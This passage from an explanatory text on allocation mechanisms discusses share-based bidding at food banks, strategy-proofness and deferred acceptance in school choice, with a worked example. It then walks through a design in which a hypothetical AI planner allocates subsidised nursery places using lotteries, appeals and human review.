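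China's dual-track prices let people trade around a plan, but buyers needed money. Feeding America's food banks instead bid with shares, which can't be bought with dollars, so a food bank with rich supporters can't use their money to outbid a poorer one. However, the system's fairness depends on the formula used to distribute shares, and bidding takes time and skill. Feeding America addressed some of these problems by offering small food banks credit and letting them bid together.

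Families would find bidding harder than food banks do. A food bank bids every week and can learn from its mistakes, but a family may apply for a nursery place only once. A family with a sick child may need far more than its allowance covers, and a planner that gives the family more shares has to verify the illness. Food banks also have a common purpose, so they have less reason to cheat each other than households competing for flats.

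### Rules that reward honest answers

Bidding well requires some guesswork about other people's bids. A rule is strategy-proof if nobody can do better by misreporting their preferences, whatever everyone else does. Boston's old system for assigning school places was not strategy-proof, because it filled each school first with children who had ranked it first. A family that tried for a popular school and failed could find its second choice already full. Experienced parents avoided this by ranking a safer school first, and parents who answered honestly lost out to them. In 2005 the city decided to adopt a strategy-proof method called deferred acceptance.

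In deferred acceptance, each child applies to their favourite school. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice. A school can still drop a child it has kept if someone with higher priority applies later. Ranking a popular school first therefore doesn't hurt a child's chances at other schools.

An example shows what the method leaves open. North and South schools have one place each, and West has plenty.

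| Child | Ranking of schools | Priority at North | Priority at South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | South, North, West | 1st | 2nd |
| Emil | North, South, West | 3rd | 1st |
| Farah | North, South, West | 2nd | 3rd |

Emil and Farah both apply to North, which keeps Farah. Emil then applies to South and displaces Dina, who applies to North and displaces Farah. South rejects Farah too, so she goes to West. Dina ends up at North and Emil at South, and each prefers the other's school.

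No family can improve its result by lying on its own. But if Farah had ranked West first, Dina would have gone to South and Emil to North, while Farah would still have gone to West. The other two families could pay Farah's family to do this, and all three would gain. A strategy-proof rule makes honesty best for each person acting alone, but a group that can make side deals can still gain by lying.

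The school district could let Dina and Emil swap officially. Emil would then attend North, even though Farah had higher priority there. So the district has to choose between honouring priorities and giving families what they want.

Strategy-proofness also covers only the rankings people submit. If priority depends on where a child lives, parents still have a reason to give a false address. And people may not believe that honest ranking is safe. Avinatan Hassidim, Assaf Romm and Ran Shorrer found that applicants to Israeli psychology programmes, which used deferred acceptance, often ranked a place without a scholarship above the same place with one, although nobody could gain from doing so. This was more common among weaker applicants, so misunderstanding the rule may hurt people who already have less chance of getting in.

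### What legal outlets cost

Allowing swaps reduces the need for secret ones, but helps only people who already have something to offer. Swaps can also hide payments, as when a rich family trades a bad nursery place for a good one and pays the difference in cash. Software that finds chains of swaps without telling families who their partners are makes these deals harder, because a family can't choose who gets its place. For the same reason, the software also prevents people from swapping as a favour to a friend.

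Resale allows more trades than swapping, because people with nothing to swap can buy. As with the rations in section 6, poor recipients can gain by selling. But the good then goes to whoever can pay, and some people will apply only to resell.

Appeals take staff time and favour people who are confident or have a good AI assistant. An allocator can recheck a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed to estimate how many other people it wrongly refused. It can also abstain in doubtful cases and pass them to a person. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (2025) finds that decision-makers in its model tend to abstain more often when applicants are strategic.

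Local officials can respond to circumstances that no formula includes, but they can also use that freedom for *blat*. Capping the number of places they control limits the possible damage, but also the number of unusual cases they can help.

### A worked design for nursery places

Suppose an AI planner has to allocate a city's 100 subsidised nursery places among the 160 families who apply. These figures are invented.

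The city first asks whether it can reduce the shortage. Charging everyone more would drive away poor families, so the city sets fees that rise with income. This makes a place less valuable to richer families and gives them less reason to cheat, but more reason to hide income. A family on the lowest fee still saves 4,000 euros a year.

Next it chooses what to score. The aim is to help families on low incomes, disabled children and parents who work. It leaves out how often parents have visited or phoned the nursery, because parents can change that too easily. For income it uses tax records from the previous year, even though these will be wrong for someone who has just lost a job.

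The city then has to turn scores into places. With a sharp cut-off, a family one point short could gain 4,000 euros by finding one more point. Colombian families with scores just above 47 had a similar incentive. The city therefore uses a lottery for a band of 20 points around the cut-off. A family at the bottom of the band has no chance of a place, and the chance rises by 5 percentage points with each point, so an extra point is worth only 200 euros. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) shows that randomness like this can improve a rule if the effort people waste on qualifying counts as a loss. The drawback is that some families will lose a place to others who need it slightly less.

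The city sets the weights using the formula for how far people shift. It had planned to give one point for each weekly hour of work. It estimates from a survey and a small paid trial that *c* is 200 euros for employees, whose employers report their hours, and 40 euros for the self-employed, who report their own. With a point worth 200 euros, employees would add 1 hour and the self-employed would add 5, which gives the self-employed a false advantage of 4 points, or 20 percentage points in the lottery. Halving the weight cuts this advantage to 1 point. It also gives less credit to parents who really work long hours, which the city accepts.

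The city publishes the formula with a calculator so that families don't have to pay an adviser to learn it. It also promises not to change the weights for two years. This gives people time to find weaknesses, but it also lets them plan around a known rule, and the city avoids constantly retraining in response to changes its own formula caused.

The lottery fills 90 places. The winners rank the nurseries, and the city assigns places by deferred acceptance, with priority for siblings and for disabled children who need a particular building. The city then runs one round of anonymous swaps among children of the same age, but excludes any nursery place that a child with one of these priorities wanted and didn't get. Some families miss a swap they would have liked. The city bans resale, because a family that doesn't need childcare could otherwise enter the lottery just to sell its place.

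Of the remaining 10 places, 5 are for successful appeals. Suppose 15 of the 70 losing families appeal, and the city rechecks 11 of the 55 who don't. If it finds 2 mistakes, there are probably about 10 among the 55, though with so few checks the true number could easily be half or double that. The city offers the 2 families the next places that open up and looks for the fault in the scoring.

Social workers allocate the other 5 places and record their reasons. If they keep choosing parents who work nights, the formula is probably missing something about night work, and the city can add it at the next revision. They could also keep choosing their own acquaintances, which would be favoritism rather than a gap in the formula. The city checks for both patterns, knowing that social workers who expect these checks may avoid some unusual but deserving cases.

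Each year the city also surveys families with young children, including those who never applied, and promises not to use the answers to allocate places. The survey costs money, but the city can use it to check its scores.

Families can still make side deals, though paying another family to leave the lottery would achieve little. If a family with a 50 percent chance withdraws and 60 others share that chance, each gains less than 1 percentage point, worth about 33 euros. But after the lottery, a deal over one popular nursery may need only three families, like Dina's, Emil's and Farah's. The city can look for such deals by checking which parents rank a distant, unpopular nursery first, but some of those parents will have chosen it because they work next door.
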